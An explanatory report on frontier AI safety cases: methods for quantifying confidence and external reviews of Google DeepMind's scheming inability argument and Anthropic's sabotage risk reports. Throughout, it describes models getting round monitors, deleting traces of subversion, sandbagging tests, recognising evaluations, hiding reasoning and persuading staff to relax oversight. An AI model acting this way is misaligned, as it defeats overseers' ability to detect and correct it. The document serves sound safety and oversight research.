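One measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the logarithm of experts' confidence in the claim after seeing the evidence divided by their confidence before. It is zero if the evidence changes nothing. For experts who go from 50% to 90% it is 0.26 (using logarithms to base 10), which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm. They recommend using several such measures, because each makes experts consider the evidence from a different angle.

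The developers and assessors also look for defeaters and try to answer each one. Any that they can't or choose not to eliminate may stay in the case as residual doubts. For example, people who check software against its requirements may make mistakes however careful they are. The author must then consider how likely it is that accepting the doubt is a mistake and how bad the worst consequence would be, and show that the resulting risk is below the threshold for concern. Many small doubts of the same kind must also be tolerable together. After that, assessors ignore the doubt in the logical assessment. In the numerical assessment, they can either ignore it or include an estimate of the chance that it will have no effect.

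This procedure is hard to apply to threats that nobody has seen before. The cyber inability argument relies on monitoring to detect novel attacks, so one obvious residual doubt is that the monitoring will miss some. To accept that doubt, the developer has to estimate the probability and damage of attacks whose methods are unknown. Barrett and colleagues found no method for this in Assurance 2.0. They suggest arguing instead that the system and its surroundings could withstand or recover from such an attack.

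Indefeasible confidence is a very demanding standard for frontier AI because new information can easily change a deployment decision, as it did when OpenAI paused its long-running model.

### Putting numbers on the cyber inability argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried to assign probabilities to parts of the cyber inability argument. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They lacked the time and access to consult people, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The process ran for up to five rounds and stopped early if the estimates were close enough together. The final figure was an average weighted towards the copies whose answers changed little between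 rounds.

The team first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions with known answers that postdated the model's training data. The panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters: its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Its probabilities were also less extreme. Calibration alone is a limited test, because a forecaster who gives every question the average rate at which the events happen can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

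The panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters to the cyber argument would turn out to be justified. Seven received between 62% and 73%, including 71% for the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring and 67% for developers' reluctance to shut systems down. The eighth, that a model might scheme and get round fine-tuning, received 19%. Over ten repetitions, the results typically varied by four to seven percentage points. This makes the procedure reproducible, but 50 copies of one model can consistently make the same error. Several defeaters are also worded only as things that "may" happen, so it is unclear what would make them true or false.

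The team calculated confidence using invented figures instead of the panel's. It applied them to the earlier example of a seven-day limit for detecting a new type of cyberattack and taking the AI system offline.

| Sub-claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The company revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
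| The company takes the system offline within one day | 80% | 70% | 56% |

Multiplying the three products gives about 22%. Including the side-claim that no delays occur between the activities, which has 80% confidence, reduces this to about 17%. Summing the doubts instead gives zero confidence, because the seven doubts total 150%. To reach 95% confidence in this small fragment, the company would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components, whichever calculation it used. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer method doesn't avoid the low result, because it also multiplies along a cumulative chain like this one.

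Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the system or the case. The rest get a score:

score = (probability that the defeater is justified + gain in confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort

Each of the three quantities can have a weight, which the team set to 1 in its example. One defeater, that past attacks had gone undetected for weeks, scored 1.38, based on an invented probability of 0.75, a gain of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6. The other, that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown protocol, scored 0.85, so the team would investigate the undetected attacks first.

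In this example the gain in confidence has almost no influence. Leaving it out changes the scores to 1.25 and 0.81 but keeps the order the same. The formula also adds together the probability that a defeater is right and a benefit that arises only if the defeater is wrong. The formula may work as a rough guide to where to start, but a team should check whether other reasonable weights change the order.

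Barrett and colleagues concluded that confidence in a complete version of the cyber case could easily fall to zero under these calculations, and that the figure for the top claim should not be taken at face value. They agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are more useful for comparing arguments and seeing how much difference better evidence would make. They still recommended the process, because looking for doubts improves a safety case even if the final number is unreliable. A more realistic aim, in their view, is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and the work done to reduce them.

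### The dispute over quantified confidence

The best-known criticism of confidence figures is a 2017 study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway. They examined 12 proposed techniques, altered the inventors' own examples, and found that every technique could produce implausible results. In one example, the argument for a system's safety was that engineers had eliminated every hazard on a list, with 85% confidence that the list was complete. Cutting that figure to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from about 89% to 86%. A safety case divided by threat model also depends on its list of threats being complete, so it would be dangerous to use a technique whose result barely changes when the list is almost certainly incomplete.

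According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway also found that inventors usually illustrated their techniques with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. They wanted more validation before anyone used such techniques to help decide whether to deploy a critical system. Simon Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could represent complicated evidence. The work involved is another obstacle. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026), Diemert and Weber try to estimate how much work three methods require as arguments grow.

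People can also rely on numbers over better judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. Engineers had serious concerns about how the rubber seals in its boosters would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the implausible results arise when a technique uses probabilities to decide whether an argument is sound. They check soundness before calculating confidence, so they would already have rejected a case whose list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete. Their calculation also responds as it should to doubt about the list. In the same example, lowering confidence in the list from 85% to 0.01% lowers confidence in safety from 76.5% to 0.009%.

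In another of Graydon and Holloway's examples, one sub-claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, so the average is 72.5%. Replacing the stronger sub-claim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this contrived, because each smaller claim would normally deserve less confidence. A firmer answer is to weight each sub-claim by its share of the concern. The ten smaller claims then share the weight of the original one, and the average stays at 72.5%.

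These replies deal with the arithmetic but not with where the numbers come from. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the inputs are subjective judgements. They are also defending their own method, and they rework examples rather than provide the kind of validation Graydon and Holloway wanted.

The strongest argument for using numbers is that the decision relies on the same judgements without them. Suppose a manager will accept a total risk of 1% and approves the data-preparing agent because of the 0.75% figure. If the risk would be 50% were the branch wrong, the manager has in effect assumed at least 99.5% confidence in the branch. Stating that figure lets a reviewer ask what justifies it. Working backwards from the acceptable risk also avoids some false precision, because people only have to say whether they are confident enough.

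### Whether the decision-maker understands the case

A manager must understand the case to make that judgement. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers show that they understand the case before they act. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its writers understood the system. The team argues that this evidence is becoming less reliable because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI tools can produce a coherent document that nobody really understands.

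Their method adds two documents to a safety case. One, the Understanding Basis, explains why the available knowledge is sufficient for a particular decision. It identifies simplifications that are not strictly true and argues that they are close enough. It also compares the case with outside knowledge and explains any surprising differences.

In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims sufficient understanding of the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, the decision-maker should be able to follow the reasoning, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and say how it might need revising. For the data-preparing agent, a manager might have to predict how the 0.75% figure would change if tired reviewers missed ten times as many attacks. The proposed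 tests include defending the case without AI help and responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI system.

A manager may rely on specialists, but has to say where and give good reasons for trusting them. The statement also lists what the manager doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, the manager may not need to know how a probe works internally if only its error rate matters. But the decision does depend on the assumption that the probe will work on a real schemer. A manager who doesn't understand that assumption has to learn more, justify relying on someone else or refuse to approve the deployment.

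Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. Four team members, supported by a research leader and the method's developer, played the domain experts and the decision-makers. The company wanted to use Gemini 2.5, and the team considered using Google DeepMind's scheming safety case as part of its own. That case covered only Google's internal use, and the harm it addressed was far larger than the company's $10 million limit on losses.

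The exercise changed the decision the company faced. The company had planned to deploy the model for general use, but the team narrowed the plan to a coding agent for product developers, and then considered only whether to invest in more safeguards and evidence before any deployment. Comparing the case with guidance on dishonest employees also revealed missing threats, such as an AI system influencing staff or helping a malicious person get access to data. In a shorter exercise, the team sketched how the method might apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, where the uncertainty and the stakes are much higher.

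The team wrote tests of understanding but nobody took them, so the trial gives no evidence that the tests can distinguish a manager who understands a case from one who has memorised a summary. The team did not analyse residual risk and confidence, and it had little evidence about the new safeguards. The trial also had no comparison group, so an ordinary safety review might have led to the same changes. Writing the statements did make team members admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build.

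A chief executive at a large company would face a harder version of this problem, because they would rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the executive could show that trust at each level is justified.

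## What reviewers found in published cases

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published an argument that their models were unlikely to cause severe harm by acting against their developer's intentions. Outside reviewers have examined both arguments claim by claim. Google DeepMind's argument looks more like a conventional safety case, but Anthropic gave its reviewers much more access.

### Google DeepMind's argument as a tree

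Phuong and co-authors published Google DeepMind's argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). Stealth is the ability to get round oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness covers what a model knows about itself and its surroundings, and its ability to use that knowledge and look for more. Google DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both abilities to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. In simpler words, the tree is:

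- **Claim:** The model could not cause severe harm in this deployment even if it were misaligned.
  - **Supporting claim 1:** A misaligned model would need both abilities to cause severe harm.
    - It would need as much stealth as the most skilled humans.
      - People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.
      - The company will oversee AI systems at least as closely as it oversees people.
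      - AI systems are similar enough to people for the comparison to hold.
    - It would need at least basic situational awareness.
      - Evidence: expert consensus.
  - **Supporting claim 2:** The model lacks at least one of the two abilities.
    - It lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans.
      - The test tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming requires.
      - The model does worse on these tasks than people do.
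    - Or it lacks basic situational awareness.
      - A model that fails the test tasks does not have basic situational awareness.
      - The model fails them.

If both supporting claims are true, the top claim follows. Because of the word "or", the model needs to lack only one of the two abilities. If the company were 80% sure that the model lacked stealth and 80% sure that it lacked situational awareness, it could be 96% sure that the model lacked at least one, provided the chances of being wrong about each were independent. They probably aren't, because a model deliberately failing tests could fail both sets.

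Google DeepMind calls this an inability argument, but it is partly a control argument because it depends on good monitoring. If the monitoring is poor, a model could do the same damage with little stealth.

### What the tests measured

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* considers two of Google DeepMind's five stealth tests good evidence. In one, the model has to notice an opportunity for subversion, take it, and then alter or delete the traces to avoid discovery. In the other, it has to phrase prohibited content so that an automated monitor misses it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, as one would expect of a model with little ability to act stealthily.

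The other three tests contribute less. One is a long strategic task in which the model must break rules covertly, but a model could also fail it by planning badly. The reviewers thought the other two provided weak evidence against the company's claim. In one of these, models tried to influence people's decisions undetected and succeeded 35–56% of the time. The reviewers thought this test measured persuasion more than stealth, but persuasion can also cause harm.

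Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness are variations on one problem, in which the model can't complete a task unless it realises that it has to change a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. The models tested did not reliably discover and remove the hidden obstacles. But a model that understands its situation might still fail because it lacks persistence or skill with tools. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, whereas a model in real use may learn about its surroundings gradually from documents, stored memory and earlier work.

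Google DeepMind acknowledged some weaknesses. It had few human results to compare with the model's and wrote that they "should be taken with a pinch of salt". It also called its pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

Two of the reviewers judged how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for claims that the model lacks the abilities the tests measure, but only weak support for claims that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. They gave no numbers because the tests overlap and the probabilities would have been highly subjective. They found that the exercise helped them think about the evidence, but that the ratings were not directly useful.

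### The external review

Six people each worked on the review for about one day a week over three months, or four person-months in total. Some had not worked on safety cases before. Google DeepMind clarified the intent of its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The published review contains no reply from the company.

The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, naming some of the argument's defeaters and releasing its tests for others to use. But they could not tell whether the argument had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card (Google DeepMind's term for a system card) cites the paper, which suggests it did. However, a later version of the company's safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the paper may have been only a research exercise.

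The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, so some of their criticisms would be too harsh for a research paper. A research paper can reasonably leave out a full list of hazards or a description of who will use the model, but anyone who relies on it to approve a deployment needs both.

#### An undefined harm and an undefined system

The paper doesn't define "severe harm". In a separate paper on its approach to safety, Google DeepMind describes it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and says that society should decide where the threshold lies. The reviewers agreed that no consensus exists but thought the company still had to say what its claim covered. To continue their work, they adopted their own definition: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Google DeepMind could also have used a provisional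 figure without claiming the right to set the threshold for everyone.

It is also unclear which system the safety case covers. The top claim refers to "model X" in "deployment Y", and the paper describes the deployment only as internal. That could mean Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The paper doesn't specify which teams would use the model, what tools it would have or who could stop it.

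The reviewers therefore drew up their own model of the system. It has 11 components, including the people who assign and review work, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools, the monitors and the logs. Google DeepMind's tests cover only one of the 11, the language model.

The other components could supply the abilities that the language model lacks. A model doesn't have to work out where it is running if its instructions describe the company's network. It may not need much stealth either, if the surrounding software lets it combine many harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence that no monitor flags. This is probably the most damaging finding, because more tests of the language model alone would not resolve it.

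#### Errors in the tree

Google DeepMind wrote in its diagram that the model "could not" cause severe harm, and in the paper's abstract that it is "almost certainly incapable" of doing so through scheming. The reviewers understood that the company had chosen the broader wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the evidence in the paper is mostly about scheming.

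The reviewers also found missing side-claims and undefined terms, such as "basic situational awareness". In several places, Google DeepMind attached evidence directly to a claim without an argument for why the evidence supports it. For example, it attached test materials to the claim that the tasks reflect the stealth needed in real scheming, but did not explain how the materials support that claim.

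The reviewers also objected to the "or" in the second supporting claim. The step is logically valid, but it relies on the first supporting claim, that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. They argued that a stealthy model without situational awareness could cause harm if its instructions contained all the information it needed, and that a model with situational awareness but little stealth could persuade employees to relax their oversight. If either is possible, a model that lacks only one ability may still be dangerous, so the reviewers recommended that the company show that the model lacks both.

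Their full list contains 20 defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already identified. The company had noted, for instance, that AI systems may act too fast for human oversight and that developers have economic reasons to watch them less closely. It considered these defeaters important but expected the case to hold for the near future. It didn't estimate the risks they posed or explain why those risks were acceptable.

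Google DeepMind used "the near future" to mean the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers pointed out that the company would spend those months trying to improve some of the abilities the case assumes are weak. Planning and understanding its surroundings make an AI agent more useful, but also better at scheming.

### Counter-examples and counter-cases

Little evidence supports the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The diagram cites "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph stating that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

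The reviewers offered the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures as counter-examples. In each, a faulty change passed through the company's normal controls and caused enormous losses. Both were accidents, but a scheming model could introduce a similar fault deliberately, and it would need little stealth if the fault looked like an ordinary mistake.

CrowdStrike is the stronger example. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone, which exceeds their threshold for severe harm. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, which is less than half that threshold, so its case doesn't refute the claim, though it does show how quickly one change can do damage. Google DeepMind could also reply that neither event significantly harmed humanity. So whether the counter-examples succeed depends on how harm is defined, and the paper doesn't define it.

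The evidence on situational awareness is also weaker than the diagram suggests. Google DeepMind cites two works as evidence of an expert consensus that a misaligned model needs at least basic situational awareness. According to the reviewers, one supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other also describes kinds of misalignment that require none, such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted.

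The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to establish its conclusion. The reviewers were not trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause harm.

The first counter-case concerns the tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a model might fail them on purpose but took no steps to rule this out. A model with some situational awareness would be most likely to recognise a test of situational awareness and hide what it knows. Google DeepMind also relies almost entirely on behavioural tests, whereas engineers in other industries combine testing with design analysis, operating experience and independent assessment.

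In the second counter-case, the reviewers argue that the company's reliance on human oversight is unjustified. The paper doesn't say who checks the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down. AI systems may also produce more work than people can check.

The third counter-case is that testing a product alone never justifies deploying it when the possible harm is severe. A developer also has to control changes, so that results for one version apply to the next. Someone independent should check the testing software, which a model with internal access might alter. The company needs managers with the authority to resist commercial pressure, and competent staff who can report problems without fear of blame.

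Much of this applies to other published arguments about frontier AI. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than failings unique to Google DeepMind. They also spent much of their time reconstructing information that the company may already have. With closer contact with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before continuing.

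### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR, a non-profit evaluator, had that kind of contact with Anthropic. Anthropic's release post, *Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, presented the 2025 report as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A commentary, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, said this was the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model. Google DeepMind's paper had come out several months earlier, but Anthropic's report was more plainly about models already in use.

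#### The pilot report, October 2025

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted report, a draft of a separate internal review and sample data from its alignment tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on and interviewed key employees. Its questions included how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower.

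This was far more than Google DeepMind's reviewers received, but METR could not check many of Anthropic's claims and had to assume the company was answering in good faith. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, and METR found them justified on balance. Readers of the public version therefore have some assurance that the company didn't remove inconvenient findings.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on each of the nine pathways, and that low risk on every pathway meant low risk overall. The third premise in the data-preparing agent's safety case relies on the same kind of inference. Here too, claiming that each pathway contributes "little" risk leaves the total uncertain.

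Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so monitors would probably notice if it were pursuing goals of its own. METR's main objection was that simple thoughts about such goals, or about being in a test, might never appear in the model's written reasoning. It called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. Anthropic's tests could have missed such reasoning, although METR thought this unlikely and didn't think it created a significant risk of sabotage.

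METR also disputed several smaller points. Anthropic cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought the two were largely unrelated. METR also thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with very expensive supporting software, such as a program that runs the model 1,000 times and takes the most common answer. Anthropic had suggested that a misaligned model would gain little from hiding its general abilities, because the company would then trust it with less work. METR disagreed because such a model might want to mislead researchers and wait for a better opportunity.

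Anthropic's exchange with METR improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication, and the final review listed three significant and nine minor issues.

#### The report on Opus 4.6, March 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the second. Anthropic shared the five passages it had redacted and answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had more doubts about the reasoning.

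| Anthropic's general claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks | Agree |
| Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals | Mostly agree |
| Current training is relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous, consistent goals | Agree |
| The assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
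| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| Limits on secret reasoning and planning make ambitious harm by Opus 4.6 very difficult | Agree |

The one "Uncertain" verdict also affects the row above it. An assessment that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them. In CAE terms, that condition is the side-claim that justifies inferring "there are none" from "we found none". Without it, Anthropic has to rely much more on its training methods and on the model's limited abilities.

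METR had two major objections. The first was that Opus 4.6 may recognise artificial test scenarios and behave better in them than in real use. The second was that other testing had revealed misaligned behaviour, such as cheating, that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. These cases were not severe, but they suggested there might be others.

The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Its main evidence was a small survey of employees, and METR did not expect the survey to detect dangerous new abilities reliably. METR also wanted specific, testable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete.

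These doubts applied to some of the individual pathways. METR fully agreed with Anthropic on five of the eight and mostly agreed on the other three, which included data poisoning. It also wanted the report to state the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. If one were, the model might have better opportunities for sabotage there than at Anthropic, and the argument about sabotage of other developers would be much weaker.

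Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised others. The company had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them but that people had checked these separately, which reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed problems with an experiment in which the model secretly completed suspicious side tasks. The model was probably worse at this than the company had reported, which was reassuring, but the mistake made METR more inclined to suspect errors in other experiments.

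METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, so the written argument alone did not fully support METR's confidence. A developer doesn't have this kind of evidence when deciding whether to release a model for the first time. A few weeks without a major incident are also weak evidence against sabotage whose effects would appear only after a later model had gone into use.

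#### The section on automated research

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR again criticised the use of a survey, citing its own research on the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to similar questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. The report and the review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so neither applied to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

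### How explicit the claims are

Anthropic's sabotage reports contain many parts of a safety case, including an overall conclusion, general claims that apply across the pathways, and a separate assessment of each pathway with its mitigating factors. The Opus 4.6 report also lists the "load-bearing" claims that must remain true for its conclusion to apply to later models.

METR noted that the pilot report did not make clear which evidence mattered most or which results would have changed the conclusion. For example, Anthropic based its claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks on test scores, informal observations and the model's similarity to earlier models, but didn't explain how much the claim depended on each. In CAE, the author would have to write an argument connecting this evidence to the claim. METR's verdicts make the structure of the reasoning easier to follow, because METR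 rated each pathway, each general claim and the step to overall risk separately.

Google DeepMind's diagram, by contrast, has a clear structure, and reviewers could find the missing arguments and side-claims by checking one node at a time. But the company supplied too little information about the system for them to judge whether the claims were true.

### Confirmation and paperwork

Safety engineers worried about weak safety cases long before AI developers adopted them. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, warns of confirmation bias among the people who write them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* follows her recommendation, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. This is why the reviewers wrote counter-cases instead of only correcting the original. They recommend naming the organisation,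 rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, partly because people are uncomfortable criticising a colleague's work.

The Nimrod Review (2009) was Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board. It found that the aircraft's safety case had missed dangers that a careful analysis could have found. The people who prepared the case assumed that an aircraft type with decades of service must be safe, and the work became a paperwork exercise. Frontier models have no comparable service record, so a few uneventful weeks of use are an even weaker reason to stop looking for dangers.

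Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision. They argue that a safety case avoids this when it develops from the developer's risk management. The developer identifies hazards, eliminates or reduces them, records what it did in a hazard log, and names a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

One example is a model that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The model learns relevant information from its pretraining data, and the developer can't remove all of it. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this sometimes fails, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then has to accept the remaining risk or fund more protection. A reader of the finished safety case can see why each safeguard is there.

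Feakins and colleagues found that the claim about novel attacks in the 2024 cyber template has evidence directly beneath it but no argument linking the two. Google DeepMind's diagram has the same fault. Feakins and colleagues also disagree with AI researchers who suggest that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for weaker systems. They argue that good management matters more when a system is very capable and opaque, because staff can't rely on understanding it.

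Some AI safety researchers object to safety cases altogether. Ryan Greenblatt thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This describes good practice but doesn't show that companies under commercial pressure will follow it. Still, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to deploy a model, and outsiders can't examine that decision unless the company writes down its reasoning.

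Some established techniques will not transfer to AI. For instance, Feakins and colleagues expect mathematical proofs of correctness to be difficult to apply to general-purpose neural networks. Developers can keep hazard logs and name risk owners without understanding a model's internal workings, so they have less reason to leave these out.

### Current practice at the three companies

OpenAI treats full safety cases as something to work towards. In its September 2026 guidelines, it writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It considers the rigour of aviation or nuclear power difficult to match because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

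The guidelines nevertheless meet several of the reviewers' complaints. Another team writes a dissenting report on the training team's safety case, and the training team has to answer it. According to 卜, the documentation has to cover the model's alignment training, its isolation from outside systems and the monitoring of its behaviour. OpenAI is to keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the senior leaders in charge of a run are directly responsible for it. After a serious incident, the company has to investigate the cause and publish its findings. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it announced them.

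*Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes different protections for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against both misuse and misalignment after release. The document also covers how the company responds to and discloses incidents. Both documents describe company-wide practice, whereas a safety case has to show that the practice is enough for a particular model.

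The reviewers studied version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. Under this version, the company may deploy a model externally only after assessing it against critical capability levels and finding the result acceptable. A model that reaches one of these levels could become dangerous without further safeguards. The framework describes its levels and safeguards for misalignment as illustrative. The tests of stealth and situational awareness belong to this exploratory part, so the company's most explicit published argument covers the risk for which its rules are least settled.

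As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a structured case that starts from all of its threat models and argues that their total risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's case covers scheming. Anthropic's broader risk reports come closest, covering several threat models in one document, but METR's sabotage reviews and its review of automated research each examined only part of the risk. OpenAI's governance framework covers several kinds of risk after external release, but it applies to internal use only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model gets around its oversight.
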